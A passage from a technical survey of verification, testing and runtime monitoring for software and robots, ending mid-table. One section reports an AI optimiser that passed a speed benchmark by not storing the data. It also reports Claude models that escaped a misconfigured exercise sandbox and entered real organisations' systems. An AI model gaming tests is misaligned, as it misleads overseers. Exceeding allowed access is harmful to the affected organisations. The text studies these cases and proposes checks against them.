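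Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the first analysis did not cover the faulty code. The analysis was meant to evaluate the technique, so the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole Executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. Repeating the model checking on the new version could have caught the error. Searching new code for the "check, then sleep" pattern that SPIN had already exposed could also have caught it, with much less effort.

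Even if verification had found no errors in the lock table, the original program might still have contained some, because Havelund and colleagues simplified it by hand and did not prove that the simplified version kept every error. All the errors they found in the model were real, but they acknowledge that the simplification may have hidden others.

### Sixteen bugs in verified servers

Nobody had verified the code that failed on Deep Space 1. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that did have machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers. A fleet of delivery robots might use one to record which robot has which parcel. The researchers read the code, tested it under difficult conditions and found 16 bugs.

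| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on the data, are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none.

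Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate could overwrite new data with old data, and a lost packet could stop clients from ever seeing an update. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. That is correct, but the network code they had supplied did not meet that assumption.

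In one case, verified code crashed because the model did not account for memory use. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a second server had to list every request the first had missed. The function that built the list called itself once per entry and kept every call open until the end, so it ran out of memory. The proof covered only the contents of the list. The server that had fallen behind could then crash the others one by one in the same way.

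Fonseca and colleagues report that nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code crashed or hung a server, although their summary table marks only eight as crashes. The Verdi and Chapar projects aimed to prove safety but not liveness. A stopped server gives no wrong answers, so it can satisfy a safety property, as the stationary robot does.

The specification bugs did not make the existing programs misbehave, but they would have let faulty ones pass. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. That version could count an "add one" request twice if the client resent it because the reply got lost. The developers confirmed that the specification allowed this but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of the required consistency did not rule out repeats. Anyone who builds on such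 a proof therefore needs to know which definition it used, and the developers added a comment to explain the limit.

Two small faults in IronFleet's tools combined to make them report success for every program, including one that asserted something false. The prover could not start because it needed 64-bit libraries and the package contained 32-bit ones. The verifier printed the number of errors the prover had found, then a second message saying that the prover had died, but the build tool read only the first message. The researchers recommend testing the tools on a program that must fail before trusting them with one that should pass.

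Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. Verified code can break a proved property only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tool fails to catch it, whereas a single mistake in the connecting code is enough to break the property.

The researchers also sampled about 550 confirmed bugs reported within a year in four unverified systems. Only 12 were in protocols, while 230 were in data storage and 160 in management tools. The researchers warn against comparing these totals with their 16 bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the breakdown suggests that a perfect proof of the protocol would prevent only a small share of reported bugs.

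The connecting code in such systems is only a few hundred lines long, so it can be tested thoroughly. The researchers' test kit duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes operating system calls fail. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including every bug in the connecting code except the memory crash. On a robot, the corresponding code reads the sensors and turns a stop command into braking.

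The study covers only three prototypes, and mainly their source code and specifications. Other parts, such as the operating system, may contain bugs that the study missed.

### Whether a proof can reach a physical machine

Some critics hold that no improvement in tools or interfaces could let a proof guarantee how a machine will behave. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that the idea of verifying a program rests on an ambiguity between algorithms and running programs. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, whose behavior people can learn only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

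Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had made the claim that Fetzer attacked. He wrote that deductive reasoning about a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. But many researchers denied that they held this view. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, accused him of misrepresenting the goals of verification by treating an absolute guarantee as its purpose.

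*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) reviewed the dispute and compared program verification with other applied mathematics. There is usually no mathematical proof that a model fits the world, but experience can justify confidence in the fit, as it does in physics. Barwise thought some advocates of verification had forgotten that the model and the machine are different. He also thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work.

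Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing altogether. He finds his colleague Avra Cohn's critique, from a year after Fetzer's, better argued. She objected to claims that exaggerated what people had verified.

Barwise adds that conclusions will be nearly right if the assumptions are nearly right and the world is continuous enough. Braking is continuous enough for a small margin to cover a small error. In the example of the ground robot on a normal floor, if braking is 1% weaker than assumed, the robot needs about a centimetre more clearance. Program logic isn't continuous in this way, so a safety margin can't protect against an error like the one in Remote Agent, which worked for most of a day and then stopped because one event arrived between two instructions.

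Fetzer is right that a proof cannot establish its own assumptions, and his argument applies more strongly to a robot on a pavement than to a program on a known processor. How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the assumptions. A timer can confirm that the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. A test stop can measure the braking, although only for the surface under the wheels at that moment. The assumption that the sensor reports every obstacle is much harder to check, because a missed obstacle does not appear in the sensor's own data. A conditional guarantee is therefore most useful when its conditions can be checked as readily as the controller's timing, and it gives little protection when it depends entirely on the sensor detecting every obstacle.

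### The same gap in AI-written software and learned robots

The dispute has returned now that AI agents write software. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that a sound proof does not close: a requirement gap between what people want and what they wrote down, and a model gap between the real world and its description.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People often realize what they want only when they see a system do something else. An engineer can describe the world more fully and prove the program correct against that description, but the fuller description is still a model and may also leave something out.

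Formal verification can give certainty about some narrow claims. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and both the requirement and the model can cover them all exactly. That certainty applies only to the arithmetic. Whether the circuit is fast enough or overheats is a separate question, and the requirements and models used to answer it have their own gaps.

Like Fetzer's, this argument is about certainty and does not establish how large the gaps are. A gap that nobody can certify as closed may still be small enough to accept, but judging that requires measurements.

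Automated search makes even small gaps in requirements and tests more dangerous because it tries so many solutions. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser that had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. It made the program about six times faster by not storing the data. The test values came from a predictable sequence, so the program kept only the starting number and recalculated each value on request. The requirement did not include keeping whatever data a client supplied, and the tests did not resemble real use. A human programmer would probably have rejected this solution as absurd. Extra AI reviewers may not help if they work from the same requirement and tests, since they can overlook the same omission.

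A false assumption can also affect an agent's own decisions. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of security exercises in which its Claude models attacked practice targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the environment. In three runs, the models reached the internet and got into the real systems of three organisations. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the models treated these systems as part of the exercise. A simple test of the isolation beforehand could have exposed the false assumption. The researchers also recommend requiring an agent to stop and ask when its surroundings contradict its instructions.

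*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a capability–assurance gap in robotics. Capability is what a robot can accomplish and across how many tasks and conditions. Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in its behaviour under stated conditions. Large pretrained models have extended capability without automatically extending assurance.

Quartey divides the problem into three questions, using the request "bring the red book on the table to the sofa" as an example. The first is whether the robot understood the request. If there are two red books, it can make a correct plan for the wrong one. The second is whether its actions had the intended effects, since the robot can command its gripper to close and still not be holding the book. The third is whether its map of the world is still accurate. The robot can make the map out of date itself by moving the book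 off the table.

He proposes a method for each. One turns the request into explicit constraints and marks the objects it refers to, so that a person can check the interpretation before the robot moves. Another updates a three-dimensional map with the predicted results of each planned action. The third trains a network to produce movements and continuously report conditions such as "the book is in the gripper", which a planner uses to choose the next step.

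Quartey acknowledges that these reports are predictions, not independent measurements of success. A network that mistakes a vase for the book could pick up the vase and report that it is holding the book, because the same mistake would produce both the movement and the report. A force sensor in the gripper would not reveal the error, because it would detect only that the gripper is holding something. The planner would need a separate way to identify the object.

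## Testing the model against the physical system

Engineers can find some of these faults before deployment by running the machine and its model under the same conditions and comparing the results. Close agreement supports applying the proof to the machine, but how strongly depends on the number of runs, who chose the conditions and how much error the requirement allows. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a review of 195 studies by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, found that many of the studies gave no rigorous measure of whether their tests were adequate. It also found very limited evidence that the methods work in industry.

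### Conformance testing

In conformance testing, a tester gives the model and the machine the same inputs and checks that the machine does only what the model allows. If the model consists of states, the machine either passes or fails. In the corrected road-crossing model, the robot may set off only when the light has just turned green. If a real robot sets off at a light that has been green for a while, the model doesn't describe that robot, so the proof doesn't cover it.

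Motion never matches a model exactly, so the tester needs tolerances for distance and time. Suppose the model predicts that a robot braking from 2 metres per second stops after 1 second and 1 metre. On the test floor the brakes take effect 0.03 seconds late, so the robot stops after 1.06 metres. Its speed lags the model's by 0.03 seconds, and its position is never more than 6 centimetres off. A tester who allows 0.05 seconds and 10 centimetres would accept this run.

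The proof then has to allow for the tolerance. The ground robot of Mitsch and colleagues needs 1.31 metres of clearance on a normal floor, or 1.41 metres if real stops can be up to 10 centimetres longer than modelled ones. Deadlines need the same kind of allowance. If the real robot must stop within 0.1 seconds and may lag the model by up to 0.05 seconds, the modelled robot has to stop within 0.05 seconds.

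Small errors in the model build up over long runs. A 1% error in the wheel diameter puts the robot's predicted position off by 10 centimetres after 10 metres and by a metre after 100. The tester can restart the model from the robot's measured position every few seconds if the proof also relies only on predictions that short. The braking proof does, because it uses predictions that extend no further than one control period and one stop.

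### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

A conformance test shows only that the tested runs stayed within the tolerance. To draw conclusions about future runs, engineers need statistics on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. They can collect these statistics from paired runs, in which the simulated and real robots start from the same state and receive the same commands.

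Suppose an engineer makes 19 pairs of braking runs and the largest difference in stopping distance is 8 centimetres. If the next pair comes from the same conditions, its difference is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds 8 centimetres is at most 1 in 20. This is the simplest case of conformal prediction. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, explains that such bounds need no assumption about how the errors are distributed. They do need exchangeability, which means that the earlier and later cases come from the same pool, so 19 pairs of runs on dry concrete give no bound for braking on wet leaves.

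The 1 in 20 figure is also an average over all the sets of 19 pairs the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a bound that is too small. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will stay below the largest observed difference, the engineer needs 59 pairs.

Pairing runs also matters when comparing success rates. Suppose the simulated and the real robot each succeed in 88 of 100 paired runs but never fail in the same one. The success rates are equal, but the outcomes differ in 24 runs, and the simulator predicts none of the real robot's failed deliveries. It lacks what Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation, meaning that a generated run ends in the same success or failure as the real one.

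### Carrying a guarantee over to hardware

An engineer can use the measured gap to extend a result about simulated runs to the hardware. Suppose the simulated robot keeps more than 8 centimetres from every obstacle in 99% of runs, and the real robot stays within 8 centimetres of the simulated one in 95%. At most 6% of runs fail either condition, so the real robot avoids collisions in at least 94%. That is far too weak for a collision requirement. The engineer would need 9,999 pairs of simulated and real runs to reduce the share outside the measured gap to 1 in 10,000 this way.

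Other bounds promise more but need stronger assumptions.

| Bound | Result for the hardware | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance | Every run is safe if every modelled run is safe by more than the tolerance | No real run ever leaves the tolerance |
| Conformal bound | A stated share of runs is safe | The next run comes from the same pool as the paired runs |
| Reachable set widened by the controller's tracking error | Every plan that passed the check is safe | The error bound holds for the real robot on the real floor |
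| Safety certificate, a function which proves that the robot stays in a safe region | The robot never leaves the region | The equations of motion describe the hardware |

If a neural network approximates the certificate, someone also has to verify the network. Wan and colleagues point to a published safety filter whose theorem covers the exact function, but which was tested using a network, without verifying it. The third bound is weaker when the system relies on cameras. Wan and colleagues describe a method that adds a limit on the error of a learned vision system, but the limit holds only with high probability and only near the training data.

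### How many trials are enough

Engineers can also test the machine without a model and count failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Showing at this confidence that the machine has at most one accident per million hours therefore takes about three million accident-free hours, the figure mentioned at the start. If one accident occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

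The test would also fail many vehicles that are safer than required. A vehicle with half the permitted accident rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without an accident, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

Small trials give imprecise estimates of ordinary success rates. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has an observed rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. The lower limit is the true rate at which 18 or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur that often. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%.

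These figures assume independent trials with a constant failure rate. Two hundred trials run in one afternoon share the same floor, light and battery, so they may provide much less information than two hundred run on different days. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the independence assumption by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous one did.

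### What a proof can save

Three million hours is a lot of testing for a team that already has a proof. Bayesian statistics can take the proof into account, but an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior distribution, which states how likely each possible failure rate is before testing. Few engineers can justify such a prior, and when the data contain almost no failures, the result depends heavily on it.

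*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real vehicle. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most *p*.

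If testing produces no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets the goal, with probability *θ*, or it is just worse than *p*. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the first, and each failure-free mile shifts the odds slightly that way. For small failure rates, the number of miles needed is

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

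Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, and the goal to one hundredth of that rate. The 70% and 95% rows below use the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical method, no prior | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
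| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the required driving by three quarters. The last row shows the danger of relying on the prior, since an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no driving because the prior already contains the conclusion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that the choice of Bayesian statistics alone doesn't justify less real-world driving. The table is consistent with this, because the reduction comes entirely from the evidence behind *θ*.

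A proof can supply part of that evidence. Zhao and colleagues are thinking of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify them without relying on machine learning. But *θ* is a belief about the car on the road. If an engineer has 3% doubt that the proof's assumptions hold there, 4% that the code matches the model and 3% that the requirement covers every way to cause a death, *θ* can still be 90%. With doubts of 5%, 10% and 15%, it may be only 70%, and the car needs 125 million more miles.

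No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. After a single death, the conservative method can also require more miles than a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. For a stricter claim of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, a car with one fatality needs 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior but 3.88 billion under the conservative method with *θ* at 90%. After a death, the least favourable prior assumes that a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

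The method is more practical when the requirement is less extreme. For an offshore inspection robot, Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles and a goal ten times better. With 90% prior confidence, the robot would need about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the classical method. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

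### A robot that hands objects to people

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compared model checking, simulation and physical trials on one task. The humanoid robot BERT 2 picks up an object and holds it out to a person. It lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. One requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for factory use, or 60% for research.

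At first the three methods gave different success rates. The probabilistic model checker PRISM gave a rate of almost 100%, and 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. In the physical trials, ten people made ten attempts each, and 88 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

The simulated robot had dropped the object in 20% of runs, which the formal model did not allow for. When the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, it failed three times. They therefore gave the simulation more realistic masses, materials and joint limits. They also added a fault in which the motion tracker loses the object, and let the simulated person pull more gently, because a gentle pull had caused seven of the 12 physical failures. After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

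The formal model needed a more basic correction.

| Change to the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None: each sensor is right 95% of the time | Almost 100% |
| Sensor error rates from the physical trials | Almost 100% |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Grip failure in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| Software crash in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

Better figures alone changed nothing, because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three were correct. The measured rates were failures per handover, but the model applied them to each reading. A reviewer can check any probabilistic model for this mistake by asking what each probability is a fraction of.

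Webster and colleagues conclude that the final agreement increases confidence in the result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had tuned both models on the physical trials. The 88.0% is the product 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three factors come from the same trials that gave 88%. A real test would have been to tune the models on five participants and predict the results of the other five.

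The physical success rate is uncertain too. If the 100 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be 80% to 94%, which is below the factory requirement. But individual participants succeeded between six and ten times out of ten, and chance alone would produce a spread that wide in only about one in 20 such experiments. Treating each person as one observation widens the interval to about 78% to 98%, which includes the requirement. The researchers found no effect of robotics experience or practice, but with ten people they could have detected only a large one.

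The disagreements were more useful than the final agreement. The crash in the last row came from the simulation, where the motion planner failed to respond once in 500 runs. This never happened in the 100 physical trials, but that many trials would often miss such a rare fault. The researchers kept the crash in the formal model as a precaution.

Some of the other requirements were tested less than the results suggest. The robot's hand had to move slowly within 10 centimetres of a person, but the simulated person never came that close, so 500 runs gave no evidence about this requirement. The robot also had to keep hold of the object if the person wasn't ready, but every participant in the physical trials was ready every time, so this was never tested on the real robot. If the person was ready, the robot had to hand over the object. It did so in all 446 relevant simulated runs but failed in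 10 of 98 physical ones, because the simulation's checker counted people as ready only when the sensors registered them as ready.

### ROVER

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues tested the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, as a regulator might, by observing its behaviour without access to its software. They wrote rules in signal temporal logic and calculated a margin for each run, positive if the run satisfied the rule and negative if it broke it. The developers then changed the robot's training to penalise the behaviour that broke the rules. Each figure below is the share of simulated runs that satisfied a rule.

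| Rule | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, return to gentle turning within 50 time steps | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

For the physical trial, the researchers had to fit the test into a small room, so they reduced the area from 5 by 5 metres to 2.5 by 2.5 and halved the robot's speed. The robot reached the goal with both versions of the software, and the retrained version took a smoother path. It also turned more often than in simulation.

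The abstract attributes a 27% improvement in smooth navigation to the physical trial. That figure matches the rise from 9% to 36% in the simulated runs, and the paper gives no pass rates for the physical runs. The trial therefore shows that the retrained software runs on hardware. It also shows a sim-to-real gap, but nobody measured its size.

Scaling down also changes what a trial can show, so a result from the small real area can't simply replace one from the larger simulated area, even for the same rule. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so at half speed a robot with the same brakes needs only a quarter of the distance. The rules also contain fixed numbers that don't scale with the room. The robot counts as near an obstacle at 0.5 metres, which is a tenth of the width of the simulated area but a fifth of the real one. At half speed, it also covers only half the distance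 in the 50 steps it has to move away.

### Cost and credibility of checkers

Every success rate depends on the person or system that judges whether a run succeeded. Wan and colleagues compare about 150 such checkers by availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources verdicts require and how early and often they arrive. Credibility is how much one can learn about the task from a high score. Across four families, they find that credibility falls as availability rises.

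| Source of the verdict | Cost | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person | High, because someone has to watch | Little, though judges can be inconsistent |
| A written rule or formal specification | Low, once the robot's state is known | Anything outside the rule, and errors in the measured state |
| A trained network | Low | Failures unlike its training data |
| The robot's own policy or predictive model | Lowest | Failures that look normal to the policy |

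ROVER's rules belong in the second row. A simulator reports exact positions, so checking a rule takes almost no effort. On hardware, someone has to measure the positions, and if the measurements come from the robot's own sensors, the same fault can cause a violation and hide it. Webster and colleagues had to use the robot's sensors for their speed and distance rules, and they recommend independent sensing for real validation.

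How credible a checker must be depends on its use. When engineers use it to rank finished robots, occasional errors tend to average out. When they train a robot against it, the training favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the checker scores highly by mistake. Wan and colleagues add that such training breaks exchangeability, so a conformal bound computed before the training no longer applies. A developer who has trained against one checker therefore needs a more credible one for the final test, such as people watching a random sample of runs.

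### Signs of a weak validation

A reviewer should first ask who chose the test conditions. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 0.1% of dry trips and 5% of wet ones, and its developer tests it on 990 dry trips and 10 wet ones. The expected failure rate in the test is 0.15%. If 30% of trips in service are wet, the real rate is 1.6%, about ten times higher. This can happen unintentionally, since people naturally test on days when the robot works. The developer can avoid the problem by drawing the test trips at random from the planned routes and seasons, or by reporting wet and dry trips separately. Webster and colleagues disclosed that they tested only trained volunteers who were trying to make the handover succeed.

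Software that has changed since the test is another warning sign. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each version of a driverless car's software needs some road testing. A record of steady improvement does not replace that testing. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 528 occasions over 51 months when a human driver took over from a Waymo car, and estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next one. They warn against using such a forecast for a safety claim, because the latest update may have broken the trend without anyone noticing until the next failure. Later versions of conservative Bayesian inference can use evidence from before an update, but some of them have to assume that the update made the system better.

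The success measure may also leave out violations. After retraining, ROVER's simulated robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 runs, but only 36% of runs met the turning rule. The average can also improve while the worst case does not. The researchers also trained a driver for a racing game, and it obeyed the rule about leaving the track in 99% of runs, up from 8%, but its worst violation was as severe as before.

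Records that lump all failures together cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A log that recorded only "four errors" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even a cautious analysis of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Recording the type of error takes more work. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

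## Monitoring whether the proof still applies

Tests before deployment show how well a model fits the machine at the time of the tests. Afterwards, brake pads wear, floors get polished and the weather changes, so the machine needs to check while it runs that the conditions of its proof still hold. The simplest runtime monitors check the requirement itself. Others check the model or the assumptions behind the proof, and can often give an earlier warning.

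### Checking a requirement during a run

Runtime verification evaluates a temporal formula on a single run as it unfolds. With its deadline restored, the requirement for the nuclear inspection robot is

G(*too_close* → F[0, 0.1] *stopped*)

or "whenever the robot is within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, it stops within a tenth of a second". Suppose a monitor receives a measurement every 0.05 seconds.

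| Time | Gap | Speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 8.0 cm | 0.5 m/s | No violation so far |
| 0.05 s | 5.5 cm | 0.5 m/s | No violation so far |
| 0.10 s | 3.0 cm | 0.5 m/s | Too close, must stop by 0.20 s |
| 0.15 s | 1.3 cm | 0.2 m/s | Must stop by 0.20 s |
| 0.20 s | 0.5 cm | 0.1 m/s | Violated |

The monitor only needs to store the time of the oldest "too close" that still awaits a stop. If the deadline passes without a stop, the violation is final, whatever the robot does later. The monitor can never report that the formula is satisfied while the robot is running, because the robot may get too close again. Without the deadline, it could never report a violation either, because the robot might still stop later.

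Sampling delays the monitor's verdict. The robot crossed the 5-centimetre line at 0.06 seconds, but the monitor started timing at 0.10 seconds. An engineer can allow for this by shortening the monitor's deadline from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds.

A monitor that checks only the critical property may report a violation when the robot is half a centimetre from an obstacle and still moving. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, consider this a basic flaw of such monitoring in physical systems. A program that breaks a rule can often be suspended while other code handles the error, but a robot can't go back in time and try something else.

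### ModelPlex

ModelPlex derives an earlier test from the proof itself: does the observed motion fit the verified model? Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain it with a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses an inflow *f* at least once every *ε* seconds, and the water level *x* then rises at the rate *f*. The proof shows that the level never exceeds the maximum *m* if the controller never chooses an inflow above (*m* − *x*)/*ε*. Apart from lower limits on the flow and the level, the resulting monitor checks that

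*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, *x*⁺ = *x* + *ft* and 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*

where *x* is the earlier measurement of the level, *x*⁺ the later one and *t* the time between them.

To derive this formula, ModelPlex starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier measurements to the later ones, which differential dynamic logic expresses with angle brackets. A robot's computer can't evaluate this statement quickly, because the model contains differential equations and arbitrary choices. Before deployment, the theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore transforms the statement into arithmetic and proves that the arithmetic implies the original, so the robot only has to insert its measurements while it runs.

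It is easy to make mistakes when writing such a monitor by hand. For example, the model resets its clock to zero in every round, so an engineer might require *t* = 0, even though time has passed by the second measurement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that if a correct monitor accepts two successive states and the earlier one satisfied the proof's assumptions, the safety proof also applies to the later one.

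ModelPlex uses three kinds of monitor. In the examples below, the tank holds at most 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller acts every 2 seconds.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | A command, before it takes effect | The limit is 0.5 litres per second, so a safe command replaces one of 0.8 |
| Model monitor | The effect, after it has occurred | An inflow of 0.2 should raise the level to 9.4, so a reading of 9.7 triggers an alarm although the tank isn't full |
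| Prediction monitor | A command, allowing for limited errors in the physics | If the real inflow can exceed the command by 0.1, the limit drops to 0.4 |

The model monitor needs some tolerance, since real valves and sensors are never exact. The prediction monitor needs a bound on how far actual behavior can deviate from the model, because no monitor can guarantee safety without one.

A bad command is easier to correct than physical behavior that deviates from the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that a fallback preserves safety if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. Their theorem for physical deviations requires the fallback to act when the deviation begins, but a monitor detects the deviation only afterwards.

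For example, suppose the ground robot from the braking theorem is travelling at 2 metres per second and starts to brake 1.01 metres before a wall, which is just enough on a normal floor. On the polished floor, its speed after 0.1 seconds is 1.9 metres per second instead of 1.8, and the model monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but by then the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop and has only 0.8, so it hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. A brief brake test on each new surface, well away from any obstacle, would have revealed the weaker braking in time.

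Measurement errors add to the delay. If every speed reading can be off by 0.1 metres per second, a drop in speed calculated from two readings can be off by 0.2. The robot may then have to brake for 0.4 seconds before the readings can rule out a normal floor, and it covers 0.72 metres in that time. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensors and actuators. Such uncertainty makes monitoring harder because the system often can't measure the quantity that causes the mismatch, so the monitor has to infer it from other quantities.

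A monitor is also a program and may contain bugs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a chain of theorem provers that carries the proof from the model to the executable monitor. It also describes using such monitors around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so that engineers don't have to verify the controller itself.

### The Simplex architecture

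A Simplex system has an unverified controller that performs well, a verified backup controller and a switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. The switch predicts the next state under the unverified controller's command. If that state lies in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

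The safe set must contain only states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. For the ground robot, the backup is the brake, and the switch permits acceleration only if the gap passes the clearance test from the braking theorem. Auto GCAS prevents aircraft from hitting the ground in a similar way, and its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The same paper describes designs that need no verified backup controller, because they compute safe paths in advance and return to the latest one if necessary.

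If engineers can prove the backup safe only in a small region, the switch will intervene in many harmless situations, which makes the unverified controller less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by constructing the region during operation to suit the current context and by switching between several backups. They report that their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples drove it.

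A system may operate safely and still accomplish nothing, like the robot that never leaves the depot. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime assurance has focused on vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the mission feasible, which includes being able to reach the remaining checkpoints within the remaining budget.

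Simplex can also protect the interfaces between components. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines it with the assumptions and guarantees of compositional verification. In the delivery robot, a Simplex monitor could check that the sensor's range still covers the clearance the braking controller needs.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

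These monitors give yes-or-no answers, but a robot can often only estimate whether an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-step framework for turning such estimates into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

1. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions. To find them, they can divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to verify each one. The boxes that pass make up the assumption.
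2. They build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds. They then calibrate the monitor by fitting a correction curve to recorded cases in which they know whether the assumption held.
3. They combine the estimates with a function that suits the logic of the proof. If safety requires both assumptions, for example, the function may multiply the two estimates.

The framework measures calibration in two main ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a monitor's confidence and how often the assumption really holds at that confidence. Conservative calibration error (CCE) is the largest amount by which the confidence is too high. For a monitor *M* and an assumption *A*,

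ECE = average of |Pr(*A* | *M*) − *M*|

CCE = maximum over *p* of [*p* − Pr(*A* | *M* = *p*)]

Suppose a brake monitor on the delivery robot has produced 1,000 estimates.

| Monitor's confidence | Estimates | Brakes were as assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 70% |
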